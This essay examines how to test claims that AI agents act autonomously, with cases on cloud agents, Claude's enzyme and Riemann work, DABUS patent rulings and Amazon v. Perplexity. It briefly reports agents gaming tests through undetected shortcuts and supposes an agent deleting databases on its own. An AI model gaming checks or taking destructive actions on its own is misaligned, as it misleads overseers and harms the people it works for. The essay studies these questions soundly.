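To prove that the cloud agent is autonomous, the firm's manager would have to specify the agent's configuration (including the exact model version), choose a sense of "autonomous", and decide in advance what result would disprove the claim.

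| Claim about the agent | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It works without human involvement | Complete logs of many ordinary jobs, with few approvals, questions or interruptions | People regularly restart it, correct it or check its work afterwards |
| It pursues a goal | It acts differently when the effects of its actions change, but not when irrelevant details do | It still deletes databases when deletion no longer saves money |
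| It has a goal that nobody gave it | The same goal appears under many different instructions, even when it gets in the way of the task | The goal disappears once it stops helping with the task |
| It governs itself by its own reasons | It has internal states that represent its principles, changing them changes what it does, and it can revise them after reflection | The reasons it gives have no effect on what it does |

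The firm could test the first two claims itself. To test the second, it could make ten copies of the account, change one thing in each, and repeat each run several times, because agents don't always do the same thing twice. Someone should also read the logs, because Lassiter and Bent report that agents often get good scores through shortcuts that tests fail to detect.

The third claim requires more than a surprising action. In the maze, the model was drawn to the key even when collecting it did nothing to help. That is the right kind of evidence, but the attraction may be only a habit. If the model also went to some trouble to get keys, by different routes and in different mazes, it would be more natural to say that it wanted them.

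To support the fourth claim, researchers would need access to the model's internal states and training records. They would also need to run the same tests on a comparison system, such as a model trained to talk about principles without following them. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, a pass is weak evidence if systems without the property pass almost as often. None of the studies described here tested for self-government, and most didn't claim to.

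Passing every test in the table wouldn't convince everyone that a system is autonomous, because on the historical and biological accounts, the right internal states aren't enough to make a goal the agent's own.

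## Finding out who did what in a single case

Even if the firm's agent passed all these tests, the owner wouldn't know whether it deleted the database on its own that Friday, since a colleague might have sent it a list of idle databases. The manager needs evidence about the act itself to defend an act claim.

The word "autonomous" rarely provides it. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a weekly column for Quanta Magazine, reported in September 2026 that mathematicians at OpenAI had solved a famous problem about fluid flow with "10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction". Both descriptions can be true, because the agents may have worked unsupervised on a problem that people chose and by a method that people suggested. Five questions help to separate the contributions:

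1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who supplied the method and the key information?
3. Who corrected the course when the work went wrong?
4. Who picked the result out from the failures?
5. What record shows this, and who made the record?

In the cloud example, the manager chose the problem by asking for a lower bill. The agent chose deletion as the method. It learned from the cloud provider that no program had opened the database in forty days, which was the key information. Nobody corrected the agent as it worked, and it had no failures to sort through. The provider's log would be the best record, as long as neither the manager nor the agent could edit it.

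Results reported as a single score can also differ in who did what. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved over half the problems in a test called First Proof, but "with varying levels of autonomy".

When an AI system produces many results, the work of picking out the successful ones is easy to overlook. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released its model's solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Some 42% of the 372 came with a complete proof that a computer can check, so software could have separated those successes from the failures. For the others, a person or another model had to judge which arguments worked. That judgment was not always reliable, since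 within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that OpenAI had used, so readers can't tell whether the prompts for the other 362 contained useful hints.

### 950 agents and an enzyme system

CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Hunt (2026), in the CNN report *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, describes the discovery as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

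Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story.

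The objection combines two doubts, one about what information the model had and one about how much guidance the agents received. If the Copenhagen results had somehow reached the model, the agents could have worked for 21 hours with nobody watching and still not have made the discovery themselves. If Anthropic's biologists had instead told the agents where to look and what sort of pattern to look for, the finding could be entirely independent of Copenhagen but owe a lot to the biologists.

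If Anthropic's reply is accurate, the Copenhagen work didn't reach the agents through training on those conversations or through a biologist who had read them. But the reply doesn't address whether biologists guided the agents, which Mestre considers the likelier explanation. Biologists who had never heard of the Copenhagen project could still have steered the agents using what they knew about CRISPR.

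The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak, because two groups that search similar databases for similar systems may well find the same one. The evidence would be much stronger if the agents had reported something the databases don't contain, such as a measurement from an unpublished experiment in Copenhagen, or had repeated one of the Copenhagen team's mistakes. Teachers use shared mistakes to catch copying, because two students working independently can easily get the same right answer but are less likely to make the same strange error.

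The number of agents matters too. If all 950 ran for the full 21 hours, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work and could have reported hundreds of patterns that led nowhere. A biologist who read these reports and recognised one as important would have contributed a great deal in an afternoon. Anthropic's case would be stronger if the agents had ranked their own findings and put this one at the top. The agents' instructions, their original reports and any messages that staff sent them during the search would settle most of these questions. The Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude could show what the team knew and when, but not whether any of it reached the agents.

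### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude. He also published a letter about the work, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length.

Alpöge chose the problem, and had planned since his student days to work on it eventually. The method came from several sources. The letter's timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced, and the proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settled a related version of the hypothesis. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and wrote that he "guided us to the right situation" for using them on the real problem. After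 that, by his account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gives an example. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, which is roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude had started to look at chains of operations called theta lifts, each of which could imitate some multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X, which means a thousand lifts for a sum of length one million. This example is more useful evidence than general praise because other mathematicians can judge how hard the step was, and anyone with the original conversation can check who suggested it.

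If Alpöge is right, Claude did not prove the hypothesis by itself, since a person chose the problem and steered the work towards the approach that succeeded. Claude may still have found some of the later steps by itself. Alpöge acknowledges that he released the complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, so he is very unlikely to have supplied all of those steps.

Alpöge has a reason to praise Claude, because he works for the company that sells it. But he had wanted to solve this problem for most of his life, and by admitting that Claude outpaced him, he gives up some of the credit. I would put more weight on a weakness that has nothing to do with his motives. Claude compiled the timeline afterwards, and where Claude was the expert, Alpöge was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that he warned might make no sense. So the account is least reliable about the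 steps where Claude contributed most.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). People still have to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both the steps and the statement of the theorem. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's own checker and a second, independently written one. He also explained why the theorems in the file amount to the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. All the checks finished without errors on 21 November.

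The proof is therefore correct, but the checks are no evidence of who found it. Lean would accept the same 17 million lines whether Alpöge had typed them all himself or Claude had produced them all from a single request. Rubinstein has drafted a guide that includes a census of the published results the Lean proof uses, so readers can see whose theorems it depends on. The census doesn't show which theorem gave Alpöge or Claude an idea.

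In an earlier case, in August 2026, Claude had more influence over which problem it solved. It was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it proved something else about prime numbers, which Anthropic calls "the unintended byproduct of that original request". Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined how the result related to earlier work. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the resulting paper as written by Claude.

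Nobody had asked for that particular result, but that doesn't mean Claude had a goal of its own. Someone searching for their keys can find a lost earring when they weren't looking for it.

### What the two records settle

| Question | Enzyme system | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Anthropic's biology lab used the agents for the search, but may have defined it broadly or narrowly | Alpöge |
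| Who supplied the method and key information? | Disputed | Alpöge and Claude, using earlier work by Stepanov and OpenAI |
| Who corrected the course? | Disputed, since Mestre suspects more human guidance than Anthropic suggested | Alpöge at first, less clear near the end |
| Who picked out the result? | Depends on whether staff or agents sorted the reports | Lean tested whether the proof was valid, and Alpöge decided to release it |
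| What is the record? | Anthropic's announcement and reply, and Mestre's account of the Copenhagen work | Alpöge's letter, with a timeline that Claude compiled |

The account of the Riemann proof shows more clearly who did what, because one person saw most of the work and described his own part in it. In the enzyme dispute, each side has only some of the evidence. The Copenhagen team knows what it told Claude, and Anthropic knows what it told the agents. A neutral biologist who could read both sets of messages would learn more than either side can by arguing.

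However, the enzyme dispute is easier to settle in one respect. If the agents really did all their work in 21 hours, someone could read every instruction they received in that time. But Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof for about six weeks, and Alpöge may not remember which of them first had an idea that they both developed.

### Whose name goes on the paper

Authorship doesn't provide a simpler record, because mathematicians disagree about the rules. At least three practices are in use. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

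When OpenAI lists only itself as the author of a proof, its name covers the model, the people who trained it and the people who wrote the prompts, so readers can't tell what any of them did. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) discusses one such proof, about distances between points in the plane. When the blog named the people who prompted the model and checked its proof, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the whole company deserved the credit, not just the people "at the end of the funnel". Crediting the whole company may be fair to the engineers when hundreds of people have helped to build a model.

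The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance most publishers follow, says that an AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026) takes a similar view in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, arguing that scientists who use such agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer for the research.

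This is a good reason to require a human author, but it concerns who will answer for mistakes, not who had the ideas. A mathematician could accept the publishers' rule and still think that Claude found the decisive step in a proof. So a list of human authors isn't evidence that humans did all the work. Claude can also be named on a paper when people contributed to the work, as when number theorists examined its August result.

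Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI that generates a valid proof may sometimes deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the declaration's position is political, not deduced from a universal concept of an author. This seems right, so nobody can use the declaration to prove that a particular AI contributed nothing original.

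In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would prefer that mathematicians care less about priority and publication records and more about understanding and judgment. This would make disputes over credit less bitter. But someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would still need to know how much help it had with its last success.

A detailed disclosure is more informative than a name. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require one, and includes his own. He used an OpenAI model to find examples and legal precedents, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. A reader can tell from this that the model supplied some of the information and none of the prose, which "I used AI" would not have revealed. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in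 mathematics papers*, checked what mathematicians disclose by opening every new paper in two fields for a week in September and recording any statement about AI. He also wanted to remind authors that they are responsible for reporting their methods.

Disclosures are still self-reports, and an author who wants credit can leave out the exchange in which the model supplied the main idea. Dated transcripts are harder to falsify, especially if someone else stores them. But even a complete transcript can't show where a model got an idea. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions a common complaint that AI systems don't properly attribute their work. A model may reproduce an argument from an obscure paper without citing it, and ruling that out would require searching the model's training data, which its developer may keep private.

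## DABUS and the untested claim that an AI invented on its own

DABUS is the subject of the best-known legal dispute about an AI inventor, which has led to rulings in half a dozen countries but produced very little evidence about what the machine did. In the disputes over the enzyme system and the Riemann proof, people could look for such evidence in messages, instructions or a letter.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, built an AI system named DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). In autumn 2018 he applied for two British patents and stated on the forms that he was not the inventor. One application was for a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with bumps and hollows that repeat at different scales and help neighbouring containers interlock. The other was for a beacon that attracts attention in an emergency by emitting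 light in a fractal pattern. Thaler and a team of patent lawyers filed similar applications around the world as test cases. They wanted to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can patent those inventions.

### What Thaler said DABUS did

*Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), a judgment of the High Court of England and Wales, quotes a statement Thaler gave the British patent office in July 2019. Thaler said that DABUS was trained only in general knowledge in the field, and that nobody had created it to solve a particular problem or trained it on special data relevant to the invention. He said it then conceived of the invention independently, and that "the machine rather than a person identified the novelty and salience" of the idea.

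Thaler acknowledged that a person could sometimes be the inventor of something a machine produced. The person might have shown inventive skill in writing a program for a particular problem, selecting its data, or recognising that an output was inventive. He said nobody had done any of these things in this case.

This is an act claim, because it concerns how two particular ideas came about. It is about Machine Autonomy rather than Person Autonomy, since a system could presumably devise a container without directing its life by values of its own. If the claim is true, at least one machine has already invented something with no human contribution beyond general training, so it matters whether anyone has checked it.

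### How DABUS is supposed to work

Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, describes DABUS as a swarm of small neural networks, each holding a group of related memories. The Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021) gives an example in which one network learned the concept of money from the words "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital". Others learned from images. People helped with the early training by presenting DABUS with basic concepts.

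Random disturbances then make the networks connect and disconnect. A chain of linked networks represents an idea, and it tends to connect to other chains that represent the idea's likely consequences. In Imagination Engines' example of a toothbrush, DABUS might link hog whiskers to a bamboo stalk, and this chain might lead to scraping teeth, removing food, limiting bacteria and avoiding tooth decay. If a chain reaches a "hot button", the company's term for a network that represents something important, the system releases a simulated neurotransmitter that strengthens the whole chain. Chains with bad consequences weaken and break up. The strongest chains become long-term memories, and people can later query DABUS about them.

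Thaler also says that DABUS has feelings. The abstract of his talk *The Non-protoplasmic Sentience Driving DABUS* (IEEE, 2023) attributes the formation of valuable ideas to the system's "subjective feelings." The company describes these feelings as chains of associated memories that can trigger the simulated neurotransmitters. That would explain how DABUS keeps some ideas and loses others, but an engineer could describe the same mechanism as a scoring rule, and it doesn't require DABUS to feel anything.

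A machine built like this could plausibly come up with combinations that nobody had specified. But the toothbrush is a hypothetical example of what DABUS would have done with that task. Neither the company nor the Australian judge traces the container from its first link to a finished design.

In an interview for *AI Inventorship*, published in May 2023 on the patent law website IPWatchdog, Thaler said that DABUS received no prompts and had "no training data per se". He said it absorbs patterns from its surroundings, through sensors or from people, who "occasionally correct" it as a parent would. According to him, it has no clear-cut goals, but people can later query it for ideas that fulfil a specific goal. Asked how long DABUS had taken to reach a significant concept, he said he didn't know when it had reached any of them, and that it could have taken seconds or years.

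The interrogation most needs explaining. Suppose DABUS had stored thousands of chains and someone then asked it for ideas about packaging. That person would have chosen the problem and might also have picked the container from many useless answers. Thaler could still truthfully say there were no prompts, because the question came after the idea had formed. His account would be much stronger if DABUS drew attention to the container before anyone asked about packaging.

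### The missing facts

Critics writing on IPWatchdog in March 2023 complained that the court cases had not addressed how DABUS made its inventions. They wanted to know what "general information" it had learned and in which field, who selected the data, and what Thaler asked it. They also wondered whether it could have invented a baby formula to go in the container.

Their best question is about the fractals. A milk carton and an emergency light have little in common, yet both use a fractal pattern. If DABUS had only a general education, arriving at fractals twice would be quite a coincidence, unless something made them likely. Thaler might have included fractals among its basic concepts, connected them to a hot button, or asked about them afterwards. DABUS might also have formed a strong association with fractals by itself and kept returning to it, as human inventors return to favourite ideas.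 The list of concepts it learned and a record of the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

The claim that DABUS recognised the novelty of its ideas is also uncertain, because the ideas may not have been new. The same critics note that patent offices had cited several earlier documents that might count against the applications, including a patent for a seamless can and a snowflake tealight holder. No office had made a final decision on this in the cases they discuss, but if the container was not new, DABUS could not have correctly identified it as new.

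Daria Kim of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich had raised the general problem before most of the rulings. In *'AI-Generated Inventions'* (2020), she argued that lawyers were debating what to do about such inventions when it was very unclear how an AI "autonomously generates" one, or how it differs from an invention that people make with the help of a computer. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* (2021), Kim, Drexl and colleagues distinguished automation, which is close to operational autonomy, from autonomy proper, which implies self-determination. A person has to set up a neural network before it can do anything, and they wrote that supposedly autonomous inventions turn out on closer examination to involve "decisive human input".

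Kim and colleagues are right that Thaler had not proved his claim. Their positive argument is weaker, since setting up a system isn't the same as devising what it later produces. A chemistry teacher may decide everything a student learns and still have no part in the student's discovery ten years later. Like the courts, they also did not examine DABUS, and relied instead on what was generally known about AI in 2021.

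### Rulings on assumed facts

The main patent decisions differ in their results, but in most of them nobody tested Thaler's account.

| Country | Result | How the authorities treated the facts |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2021 | Patent granted with DABUS as inventor | The office registers patents without examining them |
| Australia, 2021–2022 | One judge accepted DABUS as an inventor, and five judges reversed the decision | Both sides agreed that Thaler was not the inventor |
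| United States, 2021–2023 | DABUS rejected | The patent office did not challenge Thaler's account |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | DABUS rejected | The court assumed that the account was true |
| Germany, 2024 | DABUS rejected, Thaler accepted | The court did not check whether Thaler was really the inventor |
| Switzerland, 2025 | Thaler accepted | The court held that he had influenced DABUS and recognised the result |

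The British case is the clearest example of a court ruling on an AI inventor without establishing whether the AI had invented anything. UK law requires applicants to name whoever they believe to be the inventor, and the patent office doesn't have the resources to investigate every answer. The office therefore accepted Thaler's factual claims as given and rejected his application on legal grounds. Lord Kitchin, writing for all five judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), pointed out that the question of whether DABUS had created the inventions had "never been investigated".

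The court held that an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine. Thaler had argued that he was entitled to the patents anyway because he owned DABUS. The judges replied that only the inventor, or someone whose right comes through the inventor, can obtain a patent. An employer can obtain one for an employee's invention, but here there was no inventor Thaler could have acquired the right from.

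Lord Kitchin wrote that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention" because he held that only a person can be a deviser. The sentence is easy to misread as a finding that Thaler's story was false. Earlier in the judgment, he had explained that he would use "create" or "generate" for what DABUS was supposed to have done, so as not to prejudge whether it could "devise" or "invent" anything in the legal sense. He accepted for the purposes of the case that the machine had generated the designs on its own, so the court did not test that claim.

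Lord Kitchin added that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", and that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had. Thaler could have made that claim without any change to the container, the machine or what happened in his laboratory. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Patent applications must identify human inventors*, also notes that the case did not explore what it means to say that an AI generated something autonomously.

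The American courts also left the facts unexamined, for a similar reason. A federal court in Virginia decided the case by summary judgment, which allows a ruling without a trial when one side would lose even if every factual dispute were resolved in its favour. The critics on IPWatchdog quote a footnote in which the appeals court said that the patent office had not challenged Thaler's account, so the judges had to reason from it. They ruled against him in August 2022, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. According to Kim and colleagues, the Virginia judge, Leonie Brinkema, also said that the time when an AI might satisfy accepted meanings of inventorship "has not yet arrived". That may have been a reasonable view of AI in 2021, but she hadn't heard evidence about whether DABUS was an exception.

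In Australia, Justice Jonathan Beach gave Thaler his only major victory on whether DABUS could be an inventor. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for the person or thing that performs an action, like "dishwasher". Kim and colleagues answer that tools can have such names too, and that it would be absurd to treat research tools as inventors. Beach described DABUS in more detail than the other judges did, but he relied on what Thaler had told the court and qualified much of it with "apparently". He called DABUS only "semi-autonomous" and said he didn't need to discuss the concept of autonomy to decide the case.

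The patent commissioner appealed, arguing in part that Beach's factual findings went beyond the evidence. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia reversed the decision. The appeal judges worked from a short list of agreed facts, one of which was that Thaler was not the inventor. Because both sides had agreed on this, neither had reason to present evidence about it. Australia's highest court then declined to take the case. Mark Summerfield, commenting on the IPWatchdog article, wrote that the court declined essentially because it could not have examined the facts about who invented what.

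These refusals are not evidence against Thaler's account of DABUS, because the British and American courts would have refused him whether or not it was true. The South African patent isn't evidence for it either, because an office that examines nothing would also have registered a false claim.

### Thaler names himself

Two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new form for a related application and named himself as the inventor. He had reason to hope this would work. When Lord Kitchin asked during the hearing what would have happened if Thaler had named himself from the start, the patent office's barrister replied that the office would not have objected, because it doesn't ask whether the person named was really the inventor.

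But Thaler still maintained that DABUS was responsible for the inventions. He added a sentence to the application saying that DABUS had conceived them autonomously, and wrote in an accompanying note that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He told the High Court that his understanding of the law had changed but his beliefs about the facts had not. His lawyers argued that nobody yet knew how much a person must contribute to an AI's invention to count as the inventor. They said it might be enough to have trained the system, caused it to produce the invention, owned it, or been the first person to appreciate the result.

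The High Court rejected the application in September 2025. Michael Tappin, the deputy judge, declined to decide how much a person must contribute. He found that Thaler himself had clearly identified DABUS as the deviser, which made the claim that Thaler was the inventor "obviously defective". Tappin also held that Thaler had filed the application too late to benefit from the date of an earlier one.

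Thaler complained that the law was punishing him for being open, since someone who kept quiet about the AI would have faced no objection. Tappin called this "no doubt correct" and suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring applicants to disclose AI-generated inventions. Until they do, a human name on a British patent is weak evidence that a human was the inventor, because an applicant whose AI had done all the work could get a patent by not mentioning it, at least until somebody challenged the patent.

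According to the High Court's summary, a Swiss court decided in June 2025 that Thaler was an inventor because he had provided DABUS with data and training and had recognised its product as an invention. This creates another problem for Thaler's account, because he had told the British office that the machine, not a person, recognised the invention. Both could be true if DABUS flagged the idea first and Thaler then saw its value. But by his own earlier list, a person who identifies a machine's output as inventive may qualify as the inventor. The order of events therefore matters, and Thaler has said he doesn't know when DABUS has its ideas.

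### The German court's general statement

In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, went beyond the wording of the patent statute and made a claim about what AI systems can do. Thaler had offered several versions of his application for the container. The court refused the versions that named DABUS as the inventor or named no inventor. It also refused a version that named Thaler but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because the addition cast doubt on whether he was the inventor. It accepted a version that named "Stephen L. Thaler, PhD" as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

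Sandys (2023), in *Germany's latest Dabus decision aligns with European approach*, reports that a different panel of the German patent court had refused the application for the light beacon a year earlier. According to Sandys, that panel thought the office couldn't grant a patent on an AI-generated invention unless the applicant falsified the statement about the inventor.

The Federal Court of Justice avoided this result with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

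1. A person is the inventor of something found with the help of AI if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success.
2. On the current state of scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.
3. Therefore, even when someone has used an AI, it is possible to identify a person who counts as the inventor.

The second premise seems to contradict Thaler, but it is a statement about all existing systems, not a finding about whether DABUS invented the container on its own. The judges supported it with four publications from 2019 to 2023, three from law journals and one a study of the law on inventorship. Kim and colleagues had criticised Justice Beach in Australia for relying only on legal scholarship when he concluded that machines were already inventing things. The German judges relied on the same kind of source for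 the opposite claim. They also wrote that the patent office does not, in principle, check whether the applicant has named the right inventor, so they did not need to find out what Thaler or DABUS had done.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because the second implies only that a person always has *some* influence, whereas the first requires a *significant* one. The judges said that a contribution doesn't count if it is insignificant for the solution, which would presumably exclude the electrician who wired Thaler's laboratory. They left open whether it is enough to build, own or train the system, to start the search, or to choose among its results. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a particular AI's owner has done enough.

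In *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), Kim objects that the court treated the requirement as though "any human would do". Kim argues that the judges formally accepted Thaler's note about DABUS but ignored its content, even though that content gave them reason to doubt that he was the inventor. Malte Köllner, who writes on German patent law, sees the practical lesson more positively in JUVE Patent's *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions*: "There is always a human influence, what kind is of no importance".

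The court's approach can be defended as patent policy, but we can learn very little from it about how much a machine did. A patent needs an owner, and German law presumes that the applicant is entitled to it so that applications aren't held up. Anyone who thinks they are the real inventor can sue later.

### Whether any machine could be free of human influence

If "preparation or influence" includes building a system, training it or switching it on, then every machine has had some. Even a machine built by other machines would exist only because people built the first ones. A system could run alone for a century, choose its own problems and produce many inventions that nobody had asked for, and the German court's statement would still be true of it. On this reading, no possible machine could be a counterexample, so the statement can't be used to distinguish autonomous machines from others.

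It would also apply to people. When the interviewer asked why Thaler hadn't listed whoever trained DABUS as an inventor, he answered that his own parents and teachers had trained him, and that patent offices don't ask him to name his ancestors "back to Adam and Eve". He is right that training someone doesn't make the trainer a co-inventor of whatever that person later thinks of. But the comparison doesn't settle whether DABUS's training was like a general education or more like a strong hint.

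The judges probably meant something narrower, since they tied their statement to the *current* state of scientific knowledge. New research could not overturn a claim that was true of every possible machine. They may have meant that a person always contributes something to the particular solution, such as by posing the problem or selecting the result. That claim could be false, and testing it requires evidence about actual systems. Publications from 2019 to 2023 are poor evidence about the agents of 2026. In August 2026, Claude produced a result about prime numbers that nobody had requested. It isn't a clear counterexample, since a person had chosen the general subject, but the human contribution to that particular theorem may have been small.

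The firm's cloud agent could raise the same difficulty. It might, for example, try to cut the bill by devising a way of compressing backups that no engineer has thought of. The manager influenced this in the broad sense by typing the instruction, but in the narrow sense may have contributed nothing to the method and might not understand it. Under the German ruling, the inventor might be the manager or the engineers who trained the model, depending on the answer to the question the judges left open. Either outcome would settle who may apply for the patent without changing how the agent devised the method.

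### The picture and the prompts

Thaler brought a parallel copyright case over an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He credited the image to his Creativity Machine, an older design than DABUS in which one neural network generates ideas and another evaluates them. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and in 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The judges ruled that the law requires a work to be authored "in the first instance by a human being", according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

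Thaler then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether copyright can cover a work that an AI produces without a traditional contribution from a human author. The government's lawyers advised the court not to take the case, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), and on 2 March 2026 the court declined it without giving reasons. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it, and Morgan Lewis notes that the Supreme Court could still consider human authorship in a later case.

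Lawyers and journalists disagree about how the picture was made. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, writes that the machine created it "on its own". Mayer Brown first wrote in *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) that Thaler had "provided prompts" and did not edit the result, and later updated the article with his comments. Whether he prompted the machine, and with what, would make a large difference to how much of the picture was its own work, but the case reached the Supreme Court without anyone having to settle that question.

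### How someone could test DABUS

Thaler owns the computer that DABUS runs on and the copyright in its source code, so he could still allow outside engineers to examine it. They would want the list of concepts and images it learned from, the settings that determine its hot buttons, any record of what people asked it and what it answered, and the ideas that never became patent applications. If the container was one of a dozen strong ideas that DABUS had flagged, that would strongly support Thaler's account. But much of the credit for recognising it would be his if he had found it among 50,000 chains that mostly made no sense.

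The engineers could also restore DABUS to its state before it produced the two ideas, if a copy exists, and run it many times with different random disturbances. The questions should come from someone who had never heard of the patents, since someone who knew about them might ask for containers or fractals without meaning to. If useful designs kept appearing in answer to neutral questions, this would be good evidence that DABUS can invent. It would be weaker evidence about what happened in 2018, because a system that can invent without help may still have had help with the container.

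## Who is legally responsible when an AI agent acts

Thaler wanted the law to credit DABUS with an invention. When an AI agent does harm, the people who built or used it may also want to attribute the act to the agent, but to avoid being held responsible themselves. An agent has no money to pay damages, so a court that accepted this excuse could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

In August 2026 a US appeals court had to decide who is acting when an AI agent shops. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the country's main hacking law applies to such agents.

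### Who entered Amazon's store

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it searches the store for them. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit the company's AI products in its store, and Amazon repeated this after the launch. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text. Perplexity chose not to use this line to reveal when the Assistant was active, which made the Assistant harder to block.

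Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney called the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Smith (2026) wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel.

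The ruling depends on how the Assistant passes information around:

1. The user types a request into Comet, which runs on the user's own computer.
2. Comet asks Amazon's server for a page and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the store.
5. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

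Perplexity's computers therefore receive pictures of Amazon's pages but never contact Amazon's computers directly. Smith thought the clearest description of this was in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed in support of Perplexity. He added that Amazon and Perplexity described the system in the same way.

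To win under the federal law, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information from it, and that this led to losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout, and argued that the software had no intent apart from what the user told it to do. Amazon replied that the Assistant goes well beyond a browser because it acts autonomously, and quoted Perplexity's own statement that it "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it.

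Amazon, which brought the suit, stressed the agent's autonomy, while Perplexity, which developed the agent, played it down. Amazon's argument makes sense only if "autonomous" means independent of the user, because an agent that takes its directions from Perplexity's servers is not independent of Perplexity.

### The reading of the statute and the finding about the system

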